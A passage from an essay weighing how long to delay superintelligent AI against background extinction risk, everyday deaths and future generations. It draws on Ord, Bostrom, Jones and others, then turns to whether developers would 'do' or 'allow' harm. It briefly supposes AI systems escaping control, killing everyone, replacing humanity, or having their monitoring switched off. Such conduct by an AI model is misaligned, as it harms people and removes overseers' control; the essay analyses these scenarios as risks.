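Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% figure for AI combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The x in the formula is the risk if a launch happens, so it should be 20%. Using 20% hardly changes the value of a single point, but it doubles the amount of AI risk that waiting might remove.

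Ord meant his estimates to show "the right order of magnitude", according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, so the break-even delay could easily be 5 years or 50. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that none of the figures had moved very far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

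Most of the 6.7% comes from dangers that are hard to estimate. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change, the first two dangers in Aaronson's case for going ahead with AI, a probability of only 1 in 1,000 each. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and much of the rest comes from unforeseen or less familiar human-made dangers.

McAleese treats these larger dangers as step risks, which changes the calculation. Nuclear war, climate change and the other state risks add up to about 0.003% a year, while McAleese guesses that a year of safety research would reduce AI risk by one percentage point. McAleese concludes that if state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligent AI for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk, although 0.003% a year for 1,000 years comes to about 3%.

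The danger from engineered pathogens or self-replicating machines, by contrast, depends on when people learn to make them. Delaying AI by a year does harm if one of these technologies arrives during that year and a safe AI system would have helped people survive it. This is the main argument for speed in McAleese's paper. If AI comes first, humanity may have to survive only the risk from AI, whereas if it comes last, humanity has to survive the risks from the other technologies as well.

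But hurrying to develop AI before other dangerous technologies leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers to slow down the other technologies as well, a policy Bostrom called differential technological development. This would allow a longer wait for AI at less risk, but it needs more cooperation than governments might manage.

### Newer forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including AI experts and superforecasters, estimated the risks to humanity. Superforecasters have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% from all causes, 0.38% from AI and 0.0043% from causes unconnected with humans. The last figure is roughly 1 in 1.8 million a year, well within the bounds from the survival record.

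Subtracting one median from the other is rough, but it leaves about 0.6% for causes other than AI. Removing one percentage point of AI risk would then be worth waiting around 125 years. The superforecasters put AI risk at only 0.38%, however, and removing all of it would be worth waiting a little under 50 years.

Experts were more worried than the superforecasters about both AI and other risks. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert across all the fields in the tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the AI experts put the risk from AI at 3%. Together these figures suggest that one percentage point of AI risk is equivalent to about 26 years of background risk. The superforecasters' total was much lower than Ord's partly because it covered only extinction (or a population below 5,000).

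An older calculation, in a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more favourable to speed. It applied a simple model to a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and found that faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. But the answer was highly sensitive to quantities that are very difficult to estimate.

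One of those quantities is surely how much safer AI becomes with each year of waiting. McAleese's one point a year is a guess, and McAleese gives reasons why waiting could even increase AI risk. As computer hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a dangerous system, including some with no money for a safety team, and competition between them may get worse. If x rises over time, the formula favours an immediate launch, whatever the background risk. (Bostrom's paper adds a different cost of waiting, the everyday deaths that a successful AI might prevent.)

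### Would AI remove the other risks?

The break-even delays above assume that a safe launch ends every other danger. If a yearly risk k remains afterwards, each year of delay adds only h − k to the risk from other dangers, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in safety exceeds that difference. If AI would halve the other risks, then on Ord's figures cutting AI risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 30 years, rather than 15. If AI would leave them unchanged, background risk gives no reason to hurry. If k is larger than h, an early launch exposes humanity to the higher risk for longer.

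Natural dangers may be among the easier risks for AI to reduce. McAleese suggests that AI could devise protective technologies or help people settle in space, so that civilisation would survive the Earth's destruction. But natural dangers make up a tiny part of the total risk. Engineered pandemics are a much larger part, and Ord warns that language models could increase that risk by helping more people learn how to make and release new pathogens.

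A proponent of fast AI development could answer that today's AI systems already create this danger, and that a pause would leave the world without stronger systems that might detect outbreaks and design vaccines. This is a good reply if those systems would help defenders more than attackers. But if releasing a new pathogen is easier than protecting eight billion people from it, stronger AI could increase the danger.

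A survey from May and June 2026 suggests that experts don't expect AI to eliminate the other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts this chance at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. If progress is slow, the figure for AI is 2%, which the median expert takes to be about 30% of the total, implying a total of nearly 7%.

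In both cases, about 5% is left for other causes. If the experts thought that highly capable AI would make the world much safer from everything else, we would expect this share to be smaller when progress is rapid. The evidence is only indirect, since most catastrophes of this size would leave survivors, and rapid progress isn't the same as a safe launch.

Economic growth could also increase the danger after a launch. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI and finds that if the AI doesn't reduce existential risks, faster growth makes extinction more likely each year. In that case, k may exceed h.

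AI risk may also build up gradually instead of coming in a single step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller harms from AI could slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. On this hypothesis, part of the risk from AI belongs in k instead of x. The danger would then continue after a successful launch, and an earlier launch would give the harms longer to build up.

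Halting technological development can also be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can reduce the danger by bringing safety technologies sooner and by making societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is therefore typically above zero, and may easily be high.

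Dangerous experiments don't necessarily change this. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that doing experiments sooner leaves the total risk the same if people would eventually do them anyway. But faster growth increases the risk from experiments if doubling their pace more than doubles the danger per year. That may well be true of AI, if a faster pace leaves researchers too little time to learn from one system before companies build the next.

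The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the part of the argument about wealth. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objects that an earlier model by Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of existential risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect richer societies to reduce the risk.

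Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about growth in general, the most dangerous AI systems should not necessarily come sooner, because some technologies that would make waiting safer don't depend on those systems. Ord is enthusiastic about genetic sequencing that can identify an unknown pathogen in a patient or in waste water, and about better air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light in shared buildings. If such measures halved all the risk from sources other than AI, the break-even delay on Ord's figures would double to about 30 years, as it would if AI could remove only half of that risk.

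## Should everyday deaths and future generations enter the trade?

Waiting for safer AI leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. It is more certain that people will die everyday deaths in the meantime, which a safe and powerful system might have prevented. Someone who thinks a death is equally bad whatever causes it has no obvious reason to leave these deaths out. But extinction would also prevent the lives of future generations, and they have to decide whether to count those too.

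Whether to count everyday deaths and future generations matters much more than the cause of extinction. A long delay in AI development is hard to justify if we count everyday deaths and easy to justify if we count future generations. The cause-neutral view doesn't settle whether to count either, so two people who accept it can give opposite advice about AI.

### The daily toll

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of the eight billion people now alive. Multiplying the chance of extinction by eight billion gives an expected number of deaths to compare with this. A natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year gives about 92,000 expected deaths a year, as many as everyday causes kill in 13 hours. Ord's estimate of natural risk gives about 8,000 a year, or little more than an hour of everyday deaths.

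One percentage point of extinction risk from AI amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while everyday causes kill 62 million people a year. If a safe launch ended everyday deaths, removing that percentage point would justify a delay of about 15 months. Without everyday deaths in the trade, it would justify about 15 years on Ord's figures for dangers other than AI, and centuries if natural extinction were the only other danger. McAleese guessed that each year of safety research removes one percentage point. Waiting would still be justified at that rate, but not at half a percentage point a year, which would prevent only 40 million expected deaths.

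However, it is odd to count deaths because, as Decker noted, extinction changes only the timing of death for people now alive. If a death is bad because of what the person loses, as the argument for the cause-neutral view assumes, then years of life seem a better measure.

Suppose that AI cured the diseases people now die of without slowing ageing, and that each person it saved lived another ten years on average. A year's delay would then mean losing 620 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to an expected loss of 3.2 billion years of life, and removing it would justify a delay of about five years. This is longer than 15 months because most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill the young as well.

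If AI could also keep people young, the answer would go back to about 15 months, because a 90-year-old who died just before the launch would lose as many centuries of life as a child would. The case for hurrying AI to prevent everyday deaths therefore depends a great deal on how long AI would let people live.

### A 97% risk of death

In Bostrom's paper, AI does keep people young. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching now then gives people more years on average than never launching if

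(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as x is below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI extended average remaining life to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% also answers a narrow question, which is whether to launch now or never. It doesn't follow that anyone should launch at a risk of 97%, or even 50%, if waiting would make AI safer. Bostrom has a second model for the question of timing. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety research reduces AI risk. The average person lives longest if the launch comes when AI risk has fallen to

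(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 more years. If AI risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. Binder, who counted only extinction, arrived at about 1% for the same pace of research. In Bostrom's model, developers who started at a risk of 97% should wait nearly 16 years. Waiting would give the average person about 780 more years, compared with 42 if they launched at once.

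The best delay before launching AI is short if safety research is either very fast or very slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is about four years, because research soon removes most of the risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, developers should launch at once, because more people would die during a delay than the added safety would be expected to save.

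However, this model overstates deaths in the early years. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 more years of life, but only about 0.8% of people actually die each year, since most are young or middle-aged and decades from death. Using the real death rate lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to 6 or 7%. If the starting risk is 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to about ten years. The 97% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on the average length of life.

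Delay also harms some people more than others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch, so waiting a few years adds almost nothing to her chance of dying. An 85-year-old may die before a launch that is delayed by ten years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour a faster one.

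### Discounting, caution and short pauses

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3% a year as a middle value, which makes the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing. At that rate, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life today, that maximum risk would rise to about 72%.

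Discounting also lengthens the best wait. At Bostrom's death rate, with risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to a little over two and a half years. A better life after the launch shortens the wait again, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely better, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 34%, because a failed launch would lose all of that life.

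People may also be cautious about gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. To allow for this, he values each extra year somewhat less than the one before, by an amount taken from health economics studies. The adjustment is mild enough that someone with this degree of caution would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life, and a risk of about 93% for a chance at 1,400 years.

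Many people would surely refuse the 40% gamble. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining life would, on a curve of the same shape, accept about a 42% chance for the 1,400 years, which is still startlingly high but far below 97%.

Safety research probably won't proceed at a constant pace either. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. The easiest problems get solved first, so the burst may last only weeks or months, with slower progress for about a year afterward. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before releasing it widely.

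In a further version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers should usually launch within a year or two, but wait longer if the system keeps failing. The tests can expose a system that is almost certain to kill everyone, but they do not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

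Bostrom acknowledges that the paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the effects on people now alive, and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also acknowledges that it assumes a single decision-maker can set the launch date, which no one can do in practice. A badly run pause might drive research into secret programmes or become a permanent ban, so the results don't by themselves support any policy.

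Even within these limits, people now alive care about more than years of life. Many want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue after they are gone. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. This seems right about relatives, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. A person who would give up some years of life for that wish has a reason to wait that the model leaves out.

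Failure could also be worse than death. If every failed launch left people alive for 1,400 years in misery as intense as the happiness they had hoped for, the 97% would fall to just under 49%. There may also be safer ways to live longer. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline could be cut by 90% within five years without superintelligence, delaying the launch by 50 years might make sense.

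### Economic growth against extinction

AI could also make people much richer, and economists have asked how much risk that would be worth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI system that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Let g be the yearly growth, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The system should keep running as long as

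δ × v < g.

For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The left-hand side is then 6%, so running the system is worthwhile. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should switch the system off when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The system then runs for 40 years and makes people 55 times richer, with a total extinction risk of 33%. When the coefficient is 2, the system runs for only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, nobody should switch the system on at all, since δ × v is already 12%.

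Jones then considers a single risk at launch, after which growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. With a coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a person's life. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. With a coefficient of 3, the same halving raises it from 1.9% to 26.5%.

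Longer lives make so much difference because the benefit and the danger are both changes in people's risk of death. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) treats all causes of death alike: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", and only the total risk matters.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner accept far less risk in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5, and the discount rate is 3%. Launching the AI is then worthwhile only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. A risk-aversion coefficient of 1 raises the limit to about 45%, and a coefficient of 2 lowers it to about 1 in 87,000.

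Much of the gap between the two models comes from the value assigned to a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum and so have almost nothing to gain from growth. In their main case, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones puts it at 6 times. With Jones's value and no other changes, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Their calculation also leaves out any reduction in everyday deaths, and including one would raise the acceptable risk further.

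People who count only the living still have reason to worry about AI risk. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP every year on making AI safer is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. Someone who counts only the living could therefore support launching at a risk of several per cent and also think that developers spend far too little on reducing that risk.

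Discounting has a large effect on these models' results that is easy to overlook. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI system that makes everyone rich but is certain to kill them at a known later date. In the main case, launching it is worthwhile if extinction is at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 196 years from now counts for about 0.3% of what it would today, so the people who would have lived after that date hardly affect the result. Someone who gave every generation equal weight would never accept this bargain if humanity could otherwise survive indefinitely.

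### Going extinct and being extinct

Jones points out a gap in his own model. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. But if 10% of people die, humanity recovers, and many people feel that this makes a great difference.

The philosopher Émile Torres explains the disagreement by distinguishing going extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from being extinct, the state afterward in which there are no people. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. Nothing would be bad about humanity fading away because everyone freely chose not to have children, as long as nobody suffered or died early. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, for example because happy people who might have lived never do,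 or because nobody finishes the work that earlier generations began.

Everyday deaths can be as bad as the process of going extinct, but they don't lead to the state of being extinct. Almost everyone now alive will die of everyday causes in the next hundred years, and by then billions of other people will have been born. If all eight billion died tomorrow, nobody would come after them. Someone who holds an equivalence view can compare the two cases by adding up deaths or lost years, while someone who holds a further-loss view also has to put a value on the future.

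That value could be enormous. In the 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom imagined humanity spreading to other galaxies, which will last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

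The conclusion doesn't need other galaxies. Suppose that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with about 130 million births a year, as now. One percentage point of extinction risk then puts 1.3 trillion future lives at stake, as many as everyday causes would end in about 20,000 years. An impersonal consequentialist does count everyday deaths, but they make very little difference to the total. (This treats a life that never begins as no less of a loss than a death, which defenders of the person-affecting view deny.)

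Nobody could safely wait ten million years. Even if the yearly chance of extinction were only one in a million, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving that long. On the impersonal view, the danger that something else ends humanity first limits the wait. The relevant calculation therefore leaves out everyday deaths and, on Ord's figures, allows about 15 years of waiting per percentage point.

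Jones found an exception: if AI would lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future can make a larger risk acceptable. In his simplest example, the same number of people are born every year forever, and AI would double how long each of them lives. Every future generation would then have twice as much life, so a consequentialist who doesn't discount the future should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. But the example's only options are taking the risk or having short lives forever. If a century of research could make AI much safer, waiting for it would leave a few generations without longer lives but make it much more likely that all later generations had them.

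### How long would the future last?

David Thorstad, who doubted that richer societies would be safer, also objects more generally to arguments like Bostrom's. People who worry most about existential risk tend to think it is high. If it stays high, humanity probably won't last long even after surviving the present danger, so there is much less future to save.

A simple model makes the point. Suppose that humanity faces the same extinction risk R every century, and that each century it survives has the value V. Someone who removes one percentage point of this century's risk gains

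0.01 × V / R.

If R is 1 in 6, as in Ord's estimate for the coming century, removing one percentage point of risk gains 0.06 × V, or about six years of civilisation at its present value. That is far less than ten million years. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only V, the value of one more century, because humanity would face the same danger in the next. So, contrary to what one might expect, removing one percentage point gains less when R is higher.

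The risk may not stay high, however. If humanity gets through a dangerous period and the risk then falls to 1 in 10,000 a century, surviving this century is worth about 10,000 expected future centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 10,000 years. Later centuries may also be far more valuable than this one if people settle other planets. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on a forecast about later centuries, for which nobody has much evidence.

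Supporters of fast AI development can't easily use this objection. Many of them say that a safe AI system would protect humanity from other dangers. If so, extinction risk would fall after a successful launch and stay low, so a failed launch would destroy a very long future. They could still say that AI would cure diseases without making civilisation much safer, but then background extinction risk would give them no reason to hurry.

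### If AI systems replace humanity

If AI systems carried on civilisation after humans died out, a scenario Matthew Barnett calls a "catastrophe of replacement", the whole future would not be lost. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all beings that can be happy or suffer has no reason to prefer humans as such. Barnett thinks the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species that its defenders seldom admit.

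One reply is that AI systems may have no experiences, in which case a galaxy full of them would be worth nothing. Another is that they may care about things that have no value and use the galaxy for those. Barnett answers that they could equally be happier and kinder than humans, and that with so little evidence either way, nobody should assume their civilisation would be worse. If the two futures are about equally good, the choice between them depends on the effect on people now alive, so everyday deaths become central to the argument again.

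This works only if the uncertainty balances very precisely. Let s be the expected value of a future run by AI systems, as a fraction of the value of a human one. Avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk from AI is then worth 1 − s times as much as before. If s is 0.9, Bostrom's ten-million-year delay falls to one million years. If s is 0.99, it falls to 100,000 years, still far longer than any proposed delay. For it to fall to ten years, s would have to be 0.999999.

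If s is even slightly above 1, the same reasoning favours replacing humanity. Barnett doesn't draw that conclusion, but a utilitarian who counts the whole future can't reject the conclusion just because it is uncertain. The better way to reach Barnett's advice is to give the distant future much less weight from the start, as the person-affecting view does.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues against the idea that humans could be replaced without loss. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of happiness minus suffering. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy, a total utilitarian should give them all resources. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such systems receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The essay argues that even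 this compromise shows utilitarians would side with the AI systems if they had to choose.

AI Frontiers also reports a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of people who work in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the influential people it discusses would endorse extinction, but it raises the concern that some would accept a risk of extinction for the sake of a vast number of happy AI systems.

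A convinced utilitarian could reply that the essay mostly calls the conclusion appalling without showing where the reasoning goes wrong. But an appalling conclusion is some evidence against the premises, and people often reject moral theories for this reason. The faulty premise may not be the cause-neutral one, since a person can think that deaths from AI and from asteroids are equally bad and still deny that new happy beings make up for either.

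AI Frontiers instead recommends Eigenism, on which each person should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This gives people agent-relative reasons to favour those close to them, and explains why humans shouldn't hand the world over to machines that have no connection with them. But people who will live a million years from now have very little connection with anyone alive today, so an Eigenist would presumably give them little weight too. She could then no longer rely on the "Astronomical Waste" argument for caution, and she would give great weight to an ageing parent who might die before a delayed launch.

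## Is causing extinction worse than letting it happen?

The calculations so far add up deaths, lost years or lost generations, regardless of who causes them. Deontologists think this leaves out something important, and they usually argue the point by comparing two cases with the same losses.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, imagines that a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is stuck in its path. Bob could block the boulder with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and Victor dies. In another version, the boulder is lying across Bob's road. He pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Most people think Bob may leave the rolling boulder alone but may not push the stationary one, although either way Victor dies and Bob lives.

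The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. It doesn't imply that Smith, who drowned his cousin, was worse than Jones, who watched his own cousin drown, since neither had any justification. Quinn (1989) defended the doctrine as a claim about rights in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his comparison with the police, who need less reason than other citizens to enter a home without permission, but whose break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's when they have no good reason. Similarly, killing and letting die may be equally bad when nothing justifies them, even if killing requires a stronger justification.

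### Driving over one person to reach five

In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to a beach to save five people from the incoming tide. Only a narrow path will get you there in time, and someone on it can't get out of your way. Most people think you must not drive over her. The doctrine seems to explain why, because you would kill one person by driving on but only let five die by stopping.

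MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, agree with Shelly Kagan that this explanation is incomplete. Driving on would do harm, but it would also actively save five people. Suppose a death you cause counts ten times as much as a death you allow. If a life you actively save also counted ten times as much, the reason to drive on would have a weight of 50 and the reason to stop a weight of 10.

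The usual verdict therefore needs a separate principle, the harm-benefit asymmetry. This is the view that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. Each of the five lives then counts once, and the reason to stop outweighs the reason to drive on by 10 to 5.

MacAskill and Mogensen's next case suggests that saving people by your own act shouldn't get extra weight. In it, you have the only vial of a medicine and can either give it to one patient or leave it for someone else, who will use it to save five. You should clearly leave it, so it can't matter much who does the saving.

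Kagan's point affects the case for launching AI, because a launch would endanger people and might also protect them. Defenders of a launch could say that preventing a pandemic would be as much the developers' own doing as causing a catastrophe. But if the harm-benefit asymmetry is true, the two still don't have equal moral weight.

The runaway trolley is a well-known problem for both principles. A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think she may turn it, although she would then kill one person instead of letting five die. Frances Kamm responds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by imagining five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin, but it seems clear that she must leave the trolley alone. So even if she may turn it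 towards the one, the fact that she would kill someone counts against doing so.

The device that swaps a 1% chance of the asteroid world for a 1% chance of the AI world resembles the trolley case with five people on each track. With the device, though, the same people face both risks, which may affect whether they could agree to the swap.

### Whose body is it?

None of these cases explains why doing harm should be harder to justify than allowing it. Quinn's explanation is that people have authority over their own bodies. If others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, his own wishes matter only insofar as they affect that balance. His body would in effect belong to the community, which could use it in whatever way did the most good.

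The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument supports having some strong rights but doesn't show which ones. A rule that gave priority to people's rights over the upper half of their bodies would also give them a say over something.

Woollard tries to fill the gap by distinguishing two ways of intruding on a person. Causal imposition is when one person's behaviour intrudes on what belongs to another, as when Bob's boulder hits Victor. Normative imposition is when someone has to use or give up what belongs to them because another person needs it, as would happen if Bob had to give up his car and his life to save Victor. A laptop isn't really yours if anyone may take it whenever they need it, or if you have to type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden you. Woollard thinks that people's bodies belong to them only if they have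 some protection from both kinds of intrusion, and the doctrine provides both by forbidding Bob to push the boulder and permitting him to drive past.

In Woollard's example, nobody infringes your authority over your body if you get soaked in a sudden storm, even if someone next to you has a spare umbrella. An asteroid is like the storm in this respect, whereas an AI system that a company has launched may be more like the boulder.

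A consequentialist can reply that people want authority over their bodies largely so that they can go on living, and that an asteroid would end this authority as completely as an AI system would. Woollard's argument won't persuade someone who is willing to say that bodies belong to people only in a weaker sense. But that is a lot to give up, since it would permit surgeons to cut up healthy patients whenever doing so would save more lives.

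Jonathan Bennett doubted that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally. On his analysis, roughly, you do harm if most of the things you could have done would have avoided it, and you allow harm if most of them would have led to it. A company that builds a lethal AI system therefore does harm, since most ways to spend its money don't produce one, while a government that fails to deflect an asteroid allows harm, since most ways to spend its money leave the asteroid on course. It is hard to see why the share of options that lead to harm should matter morally.

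But Bennett's analysis gets some cases wrong. Howard-Snyder imagined an assassin who shoots his victim, knowing that a colleague will do it if he hesitates. Nearly everything the assassin could do leads to the victim's death, so on Bennett's analysis he merely allows the death, even though he pulls the trigger.

### Has the developer killed anyone?

Foot described four ways someone can be connected to a harmful sequence of events. They can start it, keep it going when it would have stopped, remove something that would have blocked it, or fail to stop it. She counted the first two as doing harm and the other two as allowing it. A company that trains and launches a system that kills everyone seems to have started the sequence, since nothing deadly was under way before.

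Removing a barrier is the most disputed of the four. If a man has jumped from a burning building and his enemy pulls away the safety net, the enemy seems to kill him. But if your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to stop him, you seem only to let them die. Woollard thinks you do harm if the barrier you remove belongs to the victim, but only allow harm if it belongs to you.

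A company might try to use this distinction if it switches off a monitoring program that was keeping its AI system in check, since the program was its own. But the dangerous AI system also belongs to the company. Similarly, a driver who removes the brakes from his car and then runs someone over has still killed them.

Nor does it help the company that nobody fully understands how the system works inside. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician with an enormous box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. He tells you only that if you press the button, the machinery will run and a woman in the front row will end up dead. If you press it and she dies, you have killed her, however mysterious the route. (Not knowing whether anyone will die is another matter, and raises the question of how constraints apply to risks.)

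### The system's own agency

An AI system that killed everyone would presumably be carrying out plans that nobody had given it. Quinn suggested that the doctrine may not cover remote harms that are more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing, and Woollard sets aside harms that result wholly from another person's independent will. If the system counts as a person with an independent will, its makers may only have allowed it to kill.

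MacAskill and Mogensen argue that it can be wrong to contribute to a harm even if someone else would do so in your place. They imagine a brutal dictator who wants to buy weapons from you to murder civilians and will buy them from a competitor if you refuse. It seems you should still refuse. Your refusal won't save the civilians, so the reason must be that selling the weapons would make you an active participant in killing them. The same reasoning applies to a company that defends building a dangerous AI system by saying a rival will build it anyway.

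The argument for shifting responsibility is weaker still if the AI system isn't a moral agent. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* discusses opposing views about driverless cars. Talbot and colleagues hold that such machines lack consciousness, and therefore beliefs and desires, which makes them more like natural disasters than people. If so, there is no second wrongdoer to take the blame. Christian List thinks designers could make machines that are morally responsible for what they do. In that case there may be a second wrongdoer, but the developer would be in much the same position as the arms trader.

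Woollard doubts that existing ideas settle who counts as doing what a driverless car does. Society may have to decide, as it arguably has for ordinary cars. A driver who freezes while her car skids into a pedestrian counts as having hit him, although she did nothing. But Woollard rejects the idea that nobody does harm in such cases. A driverless car taking a patient to hospital must stop for a pedestrian trapped in the road, even if the delay kills the patient.

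Cars stay more or less under their owners' control, unlike an escaped AI system. A closer comparison might be someone who lets a tiger out of its cage in a city. The tiger chooses whom to attack, and the person who released it can no longer control it, but few people would say that this person merely allowed the resulting deaths.

He would also have more reason than others to go after the tiger. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from recent work on the doctrine, a woman has poisoned a pot of tea and now regrets it. She can either warn the one person who is about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Many would say that she must give the warning, although she would normally have to save the five. A company whose system had escaped would likewise have a special duty to stop it, even if the company then couldn't prevent larger harms that it hadn't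 caused.

### Deaths that nobody intends

The company would foresee the deaths only as a possibility and would very much want to avoid them, but neither fact turns doing harm into allowing it. A driver who hits someone without noticing has killed her, and a poisoner has killed his victim even if the dose had a 20% chance of failing.

Intention matters more in other deontological theories. Under the doctrine of double effect, for example, intended harm is harder to justify than harm that someone merely foresees.

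The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rights-based theory on which the basic wrong is using people as a means without their consent. A surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs to save five others uses the patient, because the five can't survive without his body. A bystander who turns a trolley away from five people and onto a side track doesn't use the person standing there, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. A developer whose system accidentally kills everyone is like the bystander in this respect, since the cures it hoped for never depended on anyone's death.

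On this theory, the constraint against using people doesn't forbid a launch that is otherwise justified by its consequences. Someone who accepts the theory could agree with a cause-neutral consequentialist about AI. The deontological reply therefore needs a constraint against killing, not merely one against using people.

### Failing to fund asteroid defence

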